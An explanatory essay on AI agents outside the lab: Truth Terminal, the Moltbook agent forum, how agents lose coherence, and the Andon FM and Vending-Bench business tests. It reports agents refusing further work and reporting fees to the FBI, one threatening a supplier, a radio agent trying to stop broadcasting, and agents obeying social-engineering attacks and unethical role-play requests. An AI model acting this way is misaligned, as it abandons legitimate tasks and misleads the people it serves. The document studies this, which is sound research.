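In October 2024, a chatbot called Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire. It posted jokes on X (formerly Twitter), and its fortune came from traders promoting a memecoin that matched its favourite joke. In January 2026, Moltbook gave thousands of agents a forum, and within days screenshots showed agents founding a religion. Anyone could read the agents' posts, but it was much harder to tell how people had shaped them.

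### How a chatbot became rich

Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, began with the "Infinite Backrooms", a website on which two copies of Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. Know Your Meme dates the site to March 2024. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey then trained an open-weight Llama 70b model on about 500 megabytes of conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. Pirate Wires describes the bot's odd personality as an accidental result of an experiment in getting models past their safety training.

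Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* gives the main dates for Truth Terminal. The bot got its X account on 17 June 2024 and was soon posting about the "goatse singularity", a mock prophecy about an old, obscene internet image. The investor Marc Andreessen noticed it in July, negotiated with it in public and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October, somebody launched a memecoin called GOAT, and the bot endorsed it.

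*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) reports that the token's total value reached $300 million, and Blockworks later put it at $450 million. The bot's own share was worth over $1 million on paper. A viral post quoted by Daily Dot claimed that the AI was essentially worth $150 million, confusing the value of all the tokens with the value of those in the bot's wallet.

People made most of the choices that led to this money. Ayrey picked the training text and opened the account, and Andreessen decided to send the bitcoin. The bot had talked about launching a token, but an anonymous developer created GOAT and traders pushed up its price. In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey says he controls the wallet and plans to transfer it to a legal entity. He personally held GOAT worth about $490,000, though he said he had not traded it.

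It is less clear how much Ayrey shaped the posts. He told The Defiant that the bot wrote all its own tweets and that he did not insert messages into its prompts. But International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he filtered prejudiced or harmful content out of its replies before posting them. He told CIP that he also selected among "branches", the model's alternative continuations, and steered towards the more novel ones.

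These statements are compatible, because a model can write every word while a person decides which words anyone sees. Suppose a model writes ten drafts and its operator publishes the funniest. The account will seem wittier than the model usually is, even though the operator wrote none of it. Without the rejected drafts, nobody can tell how much of Truth Terminal's appeal came from the model and how much from Ayrey's selection.

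The bot's text still mattered to traders. If The Defiant's headline is right, a misspelling in one post crashed a token's price. But Truth Terminal is poor evidence that an agent can earn money by itself. Ayrey seems to share some of this doubt, since he told CIP he wasn't sure whether the agent was the model, the ideas or the bot.

### How agents joined and posted on Moltbook

Truth Terminal had one operator, whom journalists could interview, while Moltbook had thousands, most of them anonymous. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and worked much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. People could read everything, but officially only agents could post.

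An agent joined Moltbook by installing a skill, a set of files with instructions for reading, posting and voting through the site's software interface. The agent's owner linked it to an account on X. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold also used in the two-week study of agents with email and files.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the instructions in the files. By default, an agent added Moltbook to a heartbeat that ran every 30 minutes. Each time, it downloaded another file from the site with suggestions to check private messages at every heartbeat, check the feed every few hours, and post "when you have something to share". The software then showed it a list of posts, usually the newest 15, and the model chose whether to comment, vote, post or do nothing.

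Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to discuss their lives as AIs, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or share something they had helped their human with that day.

An owner could bypass all of this by telling the OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text. Owners could also schedule posts or run many accounts at once. Readers therefore couldn't tell by reading a Moltbook post whether the model had chosen the topic itself, written about a topic its owner suggested, or published the owner's words.

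### Millions of accounts and an open database

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. The site soon claimed to have 1.5 million. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that its database was open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts owned all of these agents, an average of 88 each. At first, anyone could use a simple script to register new agents in a loop.

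The database also contained the agents' API keys, which work like passwords for software. Li cites an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site, which found that anybody could use the security hole to post as any agent, so even an honest owner could not be sure their agent had written what appeared under its name. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, reset all the keys and reopened on 3 February.

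Registrations are also a bad guide to activity. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site listed more than 2.6 million agents by 12 February. Ning Li, a different researcher, collected every public post and a sample of the comments up to 10 February. They came from only 55,932 accounts, about 2% of that total.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) reports that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were due to join Meta Superintelligence Labs on 16 March and that Meta did not disclose the price. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Meta is buying Moltbook, the ridiculous social network populated by AI bots* praises the founders' idea of an always-on directory for connecting agents, which suggests that Meta was more interested in the infrastructure than in the agents' religion.

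Ning Li's claim in February that Moltbook had largely wound down by the 6th was premature. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. Li's data contained 226,938 posts, so most of the activity came after his study ended.

### What the timing of posts can reveal

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that people prompted. He reasoned that heartbeats would produce evenly spaced posts, whereas people write to their agents whenever they feel like it. So he measured how regular each account's posts were:

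coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Li classed accounts with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean) below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. An account with gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its coefficient is about 0.02. An account with gaps of 2, 95, 6 and 240 minutes has a mean of about 86 and a standard deviation of about 97, so its coefficient is about 1.1.

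Only 9,838 accounts, or 18%, had the five posts he required to classify them. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

The result depends heavily on the method. In the version Li released five days earlier, which covered a shorter period and required only three posts, 26.5% of accounts were classified as autonomous. When he measured windows of a few days, the figure was 9.2% just before the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% a few days later. Li notes that short windows tend to make accounts look more regular, but swings this large mean that 15.3% is not a stable property of the site.

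The test can also mistake autonomous agents for human-directed ones, and the reverse. The heartbeat file let the model decide when it had something to share, so an agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts only when something in the feed prompts an idea will have irregular gaps between posts, even if its owner never intervenes. Li assumed a cycle of at least four hours, while Zenity found a default of 30 minutes, so agents may have had more chances to post at irregular times than his method allows for. An account whose owner schedules an advertisement every four hours, meanwhile, will look autonomous.

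The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 1.4, so the test would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the data but doesn't mention removing the shutdown.

The shutdown is also his main evidence that the test works. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and he expected the most involved owners to return first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. But any that had also posted before the shutdown would have this long gap in their records, which would make them look irregular whoever was in charge. He compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for all accounts, which appears to come from the earlier version. The overall figure in the newer version is 54.8%.

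Li's paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In one, human-operated agents came back first. In the other, agents on a heartbeat came back first because they needed no manual setup, even though the site had reset every agent's key. The percentages could both be right because they cover different periods.

Other evidence for the test weakened between versions of the paper. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional content and to belong to X accounts with no followers. In the second version, Li found no significant link between timing and either of these. He takes this to mean that the signals measure different kinds of human involvement. That may be right, but it leaves the test with little independent support, and he had no set of accounts with known operators to check the test against.

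Very regular or very fast activity can still expose automation, as Li's best finding shows. Four accounts had written 32% of the comments he collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Much of the apparent discussion came from a few scripts. Li thinks one person ran all four accounts, though their comments were more varied than he expected.

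### Where the viral stories came from

Li looked for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted attention outside the site. He then compared how common each was before the shutdown and after the restart:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share of content before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Probably human |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster religion | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Probably human |
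| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| A secret language | Not classified | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Unclear |

None of the six began with an account that the test classed as autonomous. But most accounts on the site weren't autonomous by this test either, so three irregular first posters out of six is roughly what chance would produce.

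Li also used a crude keyword search to find first appearances. The words for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", so the first agent to use one may have had nothing to do with the posts that went viral. A falling share also doesn't prove that people had been sustaining a theme. Talk of "my human" fell by almost three quarters, even though Li attributes that theme to the site's own suggestions rather than to people's prompts.

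He also thinks that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 prophet seats remained, reads like human writing. But language models can easily produce such absurd humour, as Truth Terminal had already done, so the style is weak evidence of a human author.

Tracing individual posts gives better evidence. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people used the security hole to stage the most famous post about a secret language. Human staging therefore explains some of the most alarming stories. It is a plausible but unproven explanation for the religion and the talk of consciousness, and the site had asked agents to discuss life as an AI anyway.

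### Governance, religion and comments without replies

Several research groups studied Moltbook as a whole. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues covered its first nine days, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They report that governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion appeared within three to five days. They counted 50 communities related to religion. One religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god. Posts in favour of humans outnumbered posts against them by 21 to 1, so the agents were friendlier than the headlines implied.

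The same researchers found little conversation between agents. Of all comments, 88.8% replied to a post rather than to another comment. More than half of the posts received no comments, about half of the comments were copies of a template, and 47.3% of the communities became inactive within an hour. Agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted with 38% fewer other agents than those that wrote about it somewhat less. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between the agents' social content and their limited interaction an "illusion of sociality".

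Their most quoted figure is a reciprocity of 4.1%, which means that agents rarely returned each other's attention. Two other studies give quite different numbers:

| Study | Data | What counts as contact | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | All posts to 10 February, about 12% of comments | Comments on posts | 1.1% of links |
| Zhang and colleagues | First nine days | Interactions between agents | 4.1% of pairs |
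| Li, Ma and colleagues | English posts to 4 February | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% of links |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies define a mutual link. Suppose agent A comments on B's post and B replies to the comment. Li, Ma and colleagues count a link in each direction, so the link is mutual. Ning Li counts only comments on posts, so B would also have to comment on one of A's posts. His measure misses the most common form of conversation on a forum, and his partial collection of comments probably lowers the figure further.

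Counting pairs also gives a lower reciprocity than counting links. If 10 out of 100 connected pairs are mutual, there are 110 links and 20 of them are returned, so reciprocity is 10% by pairs and 18% by links. If Zhang and colleagues counted each pair once, their 4.1% corresponds to about 8% of links, which is closer to the 12.9% reported by Li, Ma and colleagues.

Ning Li compares his 1.1% with 20–30% for typical human social networks. A fairer comparison would apply the same definition to strangers on a forum such as Reddit, since people return a friend's attention more often than a stranger's. This makes the 23-fold difference he reports between agents and humans less certain.

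All three studies found that the discussions were shallow. Between 89% and 96% of comments replied directly to a post. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four levels deep, compared with the ten or more levels they reported for human discussions on Reddit.

### A harmless test of influence

Zenity Labs, whose parent company sells security for AI agents, wanted to know how many agents were really active and whether a stranger could get them to act. Its researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a link to a page Zenity controlled. The page only recorded the visit.

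Zenity first tested draft posts on a copy of Moltbook's feed, using its own agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The agents mostly ignored text that read like an injected command and skipped posts that looked like spam. Posts that read like interesting contributions to a discussion did better. On the real site, Zenity used several accounts and gave its own posts some early votes. In under a week, it recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries.

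Zenity counted internet addresses, not agents. An agent can use several addresses or share one with other agents, and some of the visitors may have been people or ordinary web crawlers. The count also depends on luck, because spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes. Zenity treats the count as a minimum but still considers it far too low for the huge society Moltbook advertised.

The campaign showed that a stranger could put text of their choice in front of about a thousand agents, which is the first step of the attacks through web pages and emails described earlier. Zenity also describes it as showing that an attacker could have planted much more harmful instructions, but this goes further than the test. Opening a link is normal for an agent reading a forum, and many agents that open one would refuse to hand over a password.

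Zhang and colleagues' data fit the agents' indifference to crude commands. They classed 31.9% of the attacks they found on Moltbook as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. They conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages measure how often attackers used each method, not how often it succeeded. Agents complied in 4.9% of their responses to attacks, were defensive in 7.5% and discussed the attack as a philosophical question in 17%. A comment agreeing to a request is also weaker evidence of compliance than a recorded visit, since the agent may never act on it.

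### Was there an emergent society?

Moltbook had some emergent patterns, meaning patterns that arose from many interactions without anyone planning them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found several regularities that also occur in human communities. A few agents and posts accounted for a large share of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time in a similar way. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the number of connections grew with the number of agents much as it does in human networks. When the researchers randomly rewired the network but kept each agent's number of connections, its structure changed significantly, so the high activity of some agents did not fully explain the original structure.

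Li, Ma and colleagues found tight local clusters and short paths between agents, averaging 2.4 steps. They see parallels with mature human communities. These findings don't depend on agents having beliefs or friendships, or on every post being autonomous, since a mix of agents, scripts and people can also produce regular statistical patterns.

Some of the patterns, however, may come from the site's software. Zenity found that the list of popular posts had almost stopped changing, with some posts at the top for more than 17 days. Agents kept returning to the same posts and commenting on them, and a few posts collected between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. A stuck list would produce a few very popular posts even if the agents had no preferences. Votes did not build up in the same way, because an agent's second vote for a post cancelled its first. This might help explain the main difference De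 Marzo and colleagues found from human behaviour: upvotes did not rise in proportion to the size of a discussion.

The software could also explain some of the hollowness. An agent that sees only the 15 newest posts in a constant stream will rarely meet the same author twice. In the simulated worlds of 50 agents described earlier, most communication eventually took place within lasting pairs, so low reciprocity on Moltbook doesn't show that such agents can't maintain relationships. A feed that showed agents their earlier contacts might have produced very different numbers.

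Evidence that the agents changed each other is harder to find. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for three signs of it: agents' writing becoming more alike, individual agents adapting to those around them, and lasting leaders or shared points of reference. It found none, despite the large amount of interaction. By contrast, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents drifted from their assigned personalities and wrote more of what had earned upvotes. Zenity also saw other accounts republish variations of its posts. Copying and chasing votes are forms of influence, but much weaker than a shared culture, and on Moltbook a person could have been responsible for either.

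Agents can reach agreement without anyone steering them when the task is simple enough. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a test in which agents chose between two meaningless options. They began to agree even though neither option was right and there was no reward for agreeing. Such a test can rule out secret human posting, which no study of Moltbook could do, but agreeing on one of two labels is much simpler than setting up a government.

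The claims about governance and religion are the least well supported. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues describe the agents as compressing millennia of human social development into days. But these models, like those in the Minecraft societies, had learned from human writing and could produce a constitution or a creed on request. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the agents were coordinating or only reproducing their training. Owners had also written many of the agents' personalities, and some had dictated posts.

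A rule counts as governance only if it changes what agents do. The Minecraft tax experiment, with 25 taxpayers, came closer to showing this than Moltbook did with tens of thousands of agents, because its researchers could change the tax law and see whether payments changed in response. On Moltbook, researchers could count posts about laws, tenets and currencies, but they had no comparable way to tell whether any of these changed what agents did.

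## Why agents lose coherence over weeks

Most of the agents described so far could write a decent email or look up a price, yet many of them went badly wrong over a few weeks. Coherence here means keeping to a goal, and to consistent, true beliefs about one's situation, over a long run. The field experiments suggest five ways in which agents lose it:

| Possible cause | Recognisable sign | Example |
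|---|---|---|
| Facts drop out of the context window | The agent repeats or skips work, but does better once someone points to the missing fact | Luna and the attendance rules |
| The agent treats false notes as evidence | It can cite a source for a false belief, and the source is text that it or another agent wrote | The AI Village's list of 93 contacts |
| The model drifts into another persona | Its tone and its description of itself change | Claudius and the blue blazer |
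| Agents amplify each other | Their messages become more extreme the longer they talk | The shop agents' "eternal transcendence" |
| The environment contradicts the instructions | Trouble starts when the agent meets something its instructions rule out | Claudius finding that its "email" was Slack |

One episode can fit several rows, as the two Claudius examples do, since both come from the same two days.

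### Errors and recoveries

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose that every step carries a 0.1% chance of an error from which the agent never recovers. The chance of getting through 5,000 steps is then

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

At 40 actions a day, 5,000 steps take about four months.

This calculation treats the first error as the end of the run. That is right for Freysa, which lost its whole pot in one transfer, but a shop agent that buys too much cola can notice and carry on. So let d be the chance per step that an agent on course derails, and r the chance per step that a derailed agent recovers. Over a long run, derailments and recoveries balance. If s is the share of time the agent spends derailed,

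(1 − s) · d = s · r, so s = d ÷ (d + r)

With d = 0.001, the result depends heavily on r:

| Chance of recovery per step | Average length of a derailment | Share of time derailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 steps | 91% |

While on course, both agents are equally likely to derail at any step. Halving that likelihood for the second agent would only reduce the share of steps it spends off course from 91% to 83%. A check that reliably put it back on course at the end of each 40-step day would reduce that share to about 2%, because no derailment would last longer than a day.

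A tenfold improvement in d would in principle help as much as a tenfold improvement in r, but recovery is often easier to improve. An operator can add a daily stock count this week, but may have to wait for a new model to get far fewer errors.

The formula treats d and r as fixed, which is optimistic because an agent that keeps writing notes based on a false belief probably becomes harder to correct. The formula also counts every derailed step as equally bad, so it doesn't account for mistakes that nobody can undo.

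### Andon FM

In December 2025, Andon Labs began running internet radio stations, each operated by a model from a different company. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) reports that each agent started with the same prompt and $20, enough for a few songs. Each had to develop a radio personality, turn a profit and assume that it would broadcast forever. The agents bought the music, planned the schedules, talked between songs, took calls and looked for sponsors.

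Gemini's station had the best-documented decline. In its first week, on Gemini 3 Pro, it introduced songs warmly and naturally. Within 96 hours of its launch, it was running short of material and had settled on pairing historical disasters with ironic songs. After talking about a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played the party song "Timber". Its reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down".

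On 17 December, Andon Labs moved the station to Gemini 3 Flash, and corporate jargon gradually appeared. The phrase "Stay in the manifest" was first used on 6 January. Four days later the station was using it 80 times a day, and by 14 January it was using it 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February, all the commentary followed one template, with the same paragraph structure and sign-off.

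The change of model may explain the jargon, but the phrase did not appear until three weeks after the change. The phrase more likely spread because each use gave the model another example to copy. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) provides some support for this from controlled tests of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tested drifted from their goals to some degree, and they became more prone to matching patterns as the context grew. Andon Labs could test this explanation by clearing the station's recent history and seeing whether the phrase came back.

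Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, relays a follow-up that Andon Labs published in July. The audience figures below cover the weeks after the stations launched publicly in mid-May, before which they had almost no listeners.

| Model in May 2026 | How the station developed | Listening hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Preoccupied with ethics and politics; once tried to stop broadcasting | 11,200 | $2,662 |
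| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Disasters, then jargon | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT-5.5 | Comparatively restrained | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok 4.3 | Repeated low-quality loops; Andon Labs eventually paused it | 2,400 | $505 |

The restrained station earned much less than the two more eccentric ones, so a steady agent won't necessarily succeed, at least in entertainment. Listeners also caused new problems. After someone paid Grok's station one dollar, the agent treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned the sponsorship 131 times.

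The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* stresses that the stations started under identical conditions, and the prompt, money and tools were the same. But Gemini's station ran on three model versions, and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't exist when the project began. There was also only one station per company. The differences between the stations could therefore come from the models, the version changes, or early chance events that each agent then built on.

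### Missing facts and inherited mistakes

The explanation that agents lose facts needs the least additional proof, because their context window is limited by design. Luna found the attendance rules after a person told it to search for them, which was close to a direct test of this explanation.

Instructions can also lose their influence while they are still in the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect, including one by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt carries less weight as the rest of the text grows. A 2,000-token prompt makes up 20% of a 10,000-token context but only 1% of a 200,000-token context. Models don't weigh all text equally, so these shares are only a rough guide to the prompt's influence, and the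 mechanism remains a hypothesis.

There is experimental evidence that agents repeat mistakes they find in their records. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, the stronger models often continued in the wrong direction.

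This result matters to any operator who changes models in the middle of a run, as Andon Labs did at the café and the radio stations, because a new model that would have managed well from the start may carry on its predecessor's habits. The result also supports the second row of the table of causes, although the agents in this experiment inherited a pattern of behaviour, whereas the AI Village agents inherited a false fact.

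### Drift into another persona

Developers train a language model to act as a helpful assistant, but it has also learned from human writing how to imitate many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open-weight models moved away from the assistant character. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, while the models answered questions normally and while they played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its behavior matches the assistant character.

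The researchers then had other models play users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about AI consciousness. Models that the researchers artificially pushed far from the assistant often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, similar to the messages the two shop agents sent each other at night.

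A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, whose content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Ordinary requests could also move a model back along the axis. In one conversation, a model playing an insider-trading broker had agreed to every unethical request. After it had answered enough practical questions, it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

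These results suggest that practical work, unlike aimless conversation, keeps an agent steady. They fit Andon Labs' observation that reminding its shop agents about profit often got them to focus on business again. But the three models tested had no system prompt and were much smaller than the ones in the shops.

Practical work may also protect an agent less from drift over longer periods. *ContextEcho* (2026) puts 25 test questions to the model at 12 points in real coding sessions, one of which lasted 1,242 turns. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), the average drift of 23 models ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Some models barely changed, while the one that drifted most moved by more than a quarter of the scale. Lu and colleagues may have seen little drift in coding because their conversations were short. Neither study shows that agents with a changed style do worse work.

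Persona drift is measurable, but its role in the shop is still a guess because nobody measured the model's activations while Claudius was describing its blazer.

### Models talking to each other

The most consistent drift occurs when two copies of a model talk without a task. In tests described in the Claude 4 system card, a report on the models' behaviour and safety, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, blank messages or emoji, including 2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript.

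Having a task reduced this drift but didn't prevent it. When Opus 4 had a specific task or role in automated safety tests, it still reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. Letting the two copies end their conversation did seem to prevent the drift. They usually stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

Later Claude models tend to discuss other subjects. In the newer tests summarized in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%) and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%).

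Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found the same kind of convergence across several companies' models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a region specific to that model, whatever the topic. The squared distance between each model's final replies and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among the model's own final replies. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds.

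When different models were paired, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Running the office shop's CEO agent on another company's model might have reduced the two agents' shared blind spots, but the more influential model could still have changed how the other behaved.

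This study also makes it more likely that the radio stations diverged partly because of their models. A station that reads back its own broadcasts resembles a model talking to a copy of itself, though the debate lasted only 20 turns and the stations were on air for five months.

It is less clear why the drift builds up. One explanation, which Ko and Geiping trace to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. If every reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the last, enthusiasm would grow about 17-fold in 30 replies (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). This explanation fits the pattern but is still a hypothesis, and Ko and Geiping consider the phenomenon poorly understood.

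None of these studies tests the last candidate cause, an environment that contradicts the instructions. The main evidence for it is the identity episode, which happened once and had several other possible causes. A simple test would be to run the same simulated shop many times, tell half of the agents truthfully that they are using Slack and the other half falsely that they are using email, and count the breakdowns in each group.

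### Remedies

External checks have the best evidence of working, especially when they don't rely on another model's judgement. Uchibeke's replays showed that a payment limit set in code works however confused the agent is. In the AI Village, network tests helped persuade Gemini 2.5 Pro that its saboteur was imaginary. A second agent is a weaker check because it can drift along with the first, as the CEO agent did.

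Structured records seem to help too. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 research agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. In the first participating laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Nobody ran the same project without a ledger for comparison, and the results were easier to check than those of an agent running a shop, because anyone could rerun the code. Still, a ledger would have exposed the AI Village's claims about Heifer International, because there was no file to link them to.

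The people running Anthropic's shop thought written procedures helped it. But such procedures work only if the agent receives them when they apply, as Luna's forgotten lateness policy showed.

Restarts have a mixed record. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that a clean history would remove one source of trouble. But regular restarts didn't stop the AI Village agents from searching for the imaginary contact list, because each session began with the same false notes. A restart can remove a bad pattern from the recent history, but it can't correct a false belief that the agent reads back in from its notes. Restarts would probably work better if the scaffold rebuilt the agent's picture of the business from bank statements, orders and stock counts rather than from the agent's own notes, though the agent would then lose some true and useful notes.

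Stronger models drift less in some respects. The recent agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* withstood pressure well, and the AI Village's late-2025 models abandoned fewer goals. But stronger models still inherited a weaker agent's drift, and newer Claude models still converged on favourite subjects when they talked to themselves. Upgrading the model will probably reduce d more reliably than it will correct a derailment already under way.

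A more experimental remedy acts inside the model. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the model whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum. The formula raises the position to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying this to several layers at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-play, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a shop owner who rents a closed model over the internet can't use it. The researchers tested it on short conversations, not on agents that had been running for weeks.

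## Simulated businesses, real businesses and whether an agent can support itself

Vending-Bench, the simulation that led to Anthropic's office shop, measures how well agents stay coherent. Recent models make thousands of dollars in its successor, while the real shops have mostly lost money.

### One vending machine, five runs per model

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for products and emails wholesalers. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. A second agent acts as the worker who stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

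Once a day, the simulation uses a formula, rather than individual simulated customers, to calculate how many of each product people buy. The formula takes into account the price, the weekday, the month and the weather. GPT-4o estimates each product's normal price, its normal sales and its price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. For example, if a drink with an elasticity of 1.5 normally sells ten a day at $2, and the agent raises the price by 10% to $2.20, sales drop by 15% to 8.5 before the other adjustments.

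A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which means its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person had a single attempt:

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
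| Human | $844 | One attempt only |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's average doesn't show how much its runs differed. It increased its net worth in three of them but sold nothing in its worst run.

### The call to the FBI

Many of the breakdowns started when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had. A supplier's email gave the delivery day, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods were already there. When it told its helper to stock them, it got error messages. It usually then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of waiting a few hours for the goods.

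In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. It refused every later prompt to continue, and once wrote that the business was physically non-existent. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay it back. One o3-mini agent described its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, for about 1,300 messages.

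A few agents recovered. One running on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, begged for something else to do and began writing about itself as a character in a story. When the character checked its inbox, the agent noticed from the date of an email that it had tried to stock its goods before they arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents stopped selling when their context windows filled up. The scaffold gave each agent only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history reached this limit, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they suggest that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

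That conclusion is too strong. The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the other eight models give a figure of about 0.81. The higher figure also proves little, because a model that uses fewer messages per day gets through more simulated days before either event. Old facts start to drop out only once the context window is full, so an agent that fails weeks later may well have forgotten something. The results are better evidence against the idea that long inputs alone confuse the models, since agents limited to 10,000 tokens also deteriorated. An agent can misread a delivery date without forgetting anything, while the email is still in its context.

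### Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. The starting sum and daily fee are the same as in the first version, but some suppliers now overcharge or switch the terms, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

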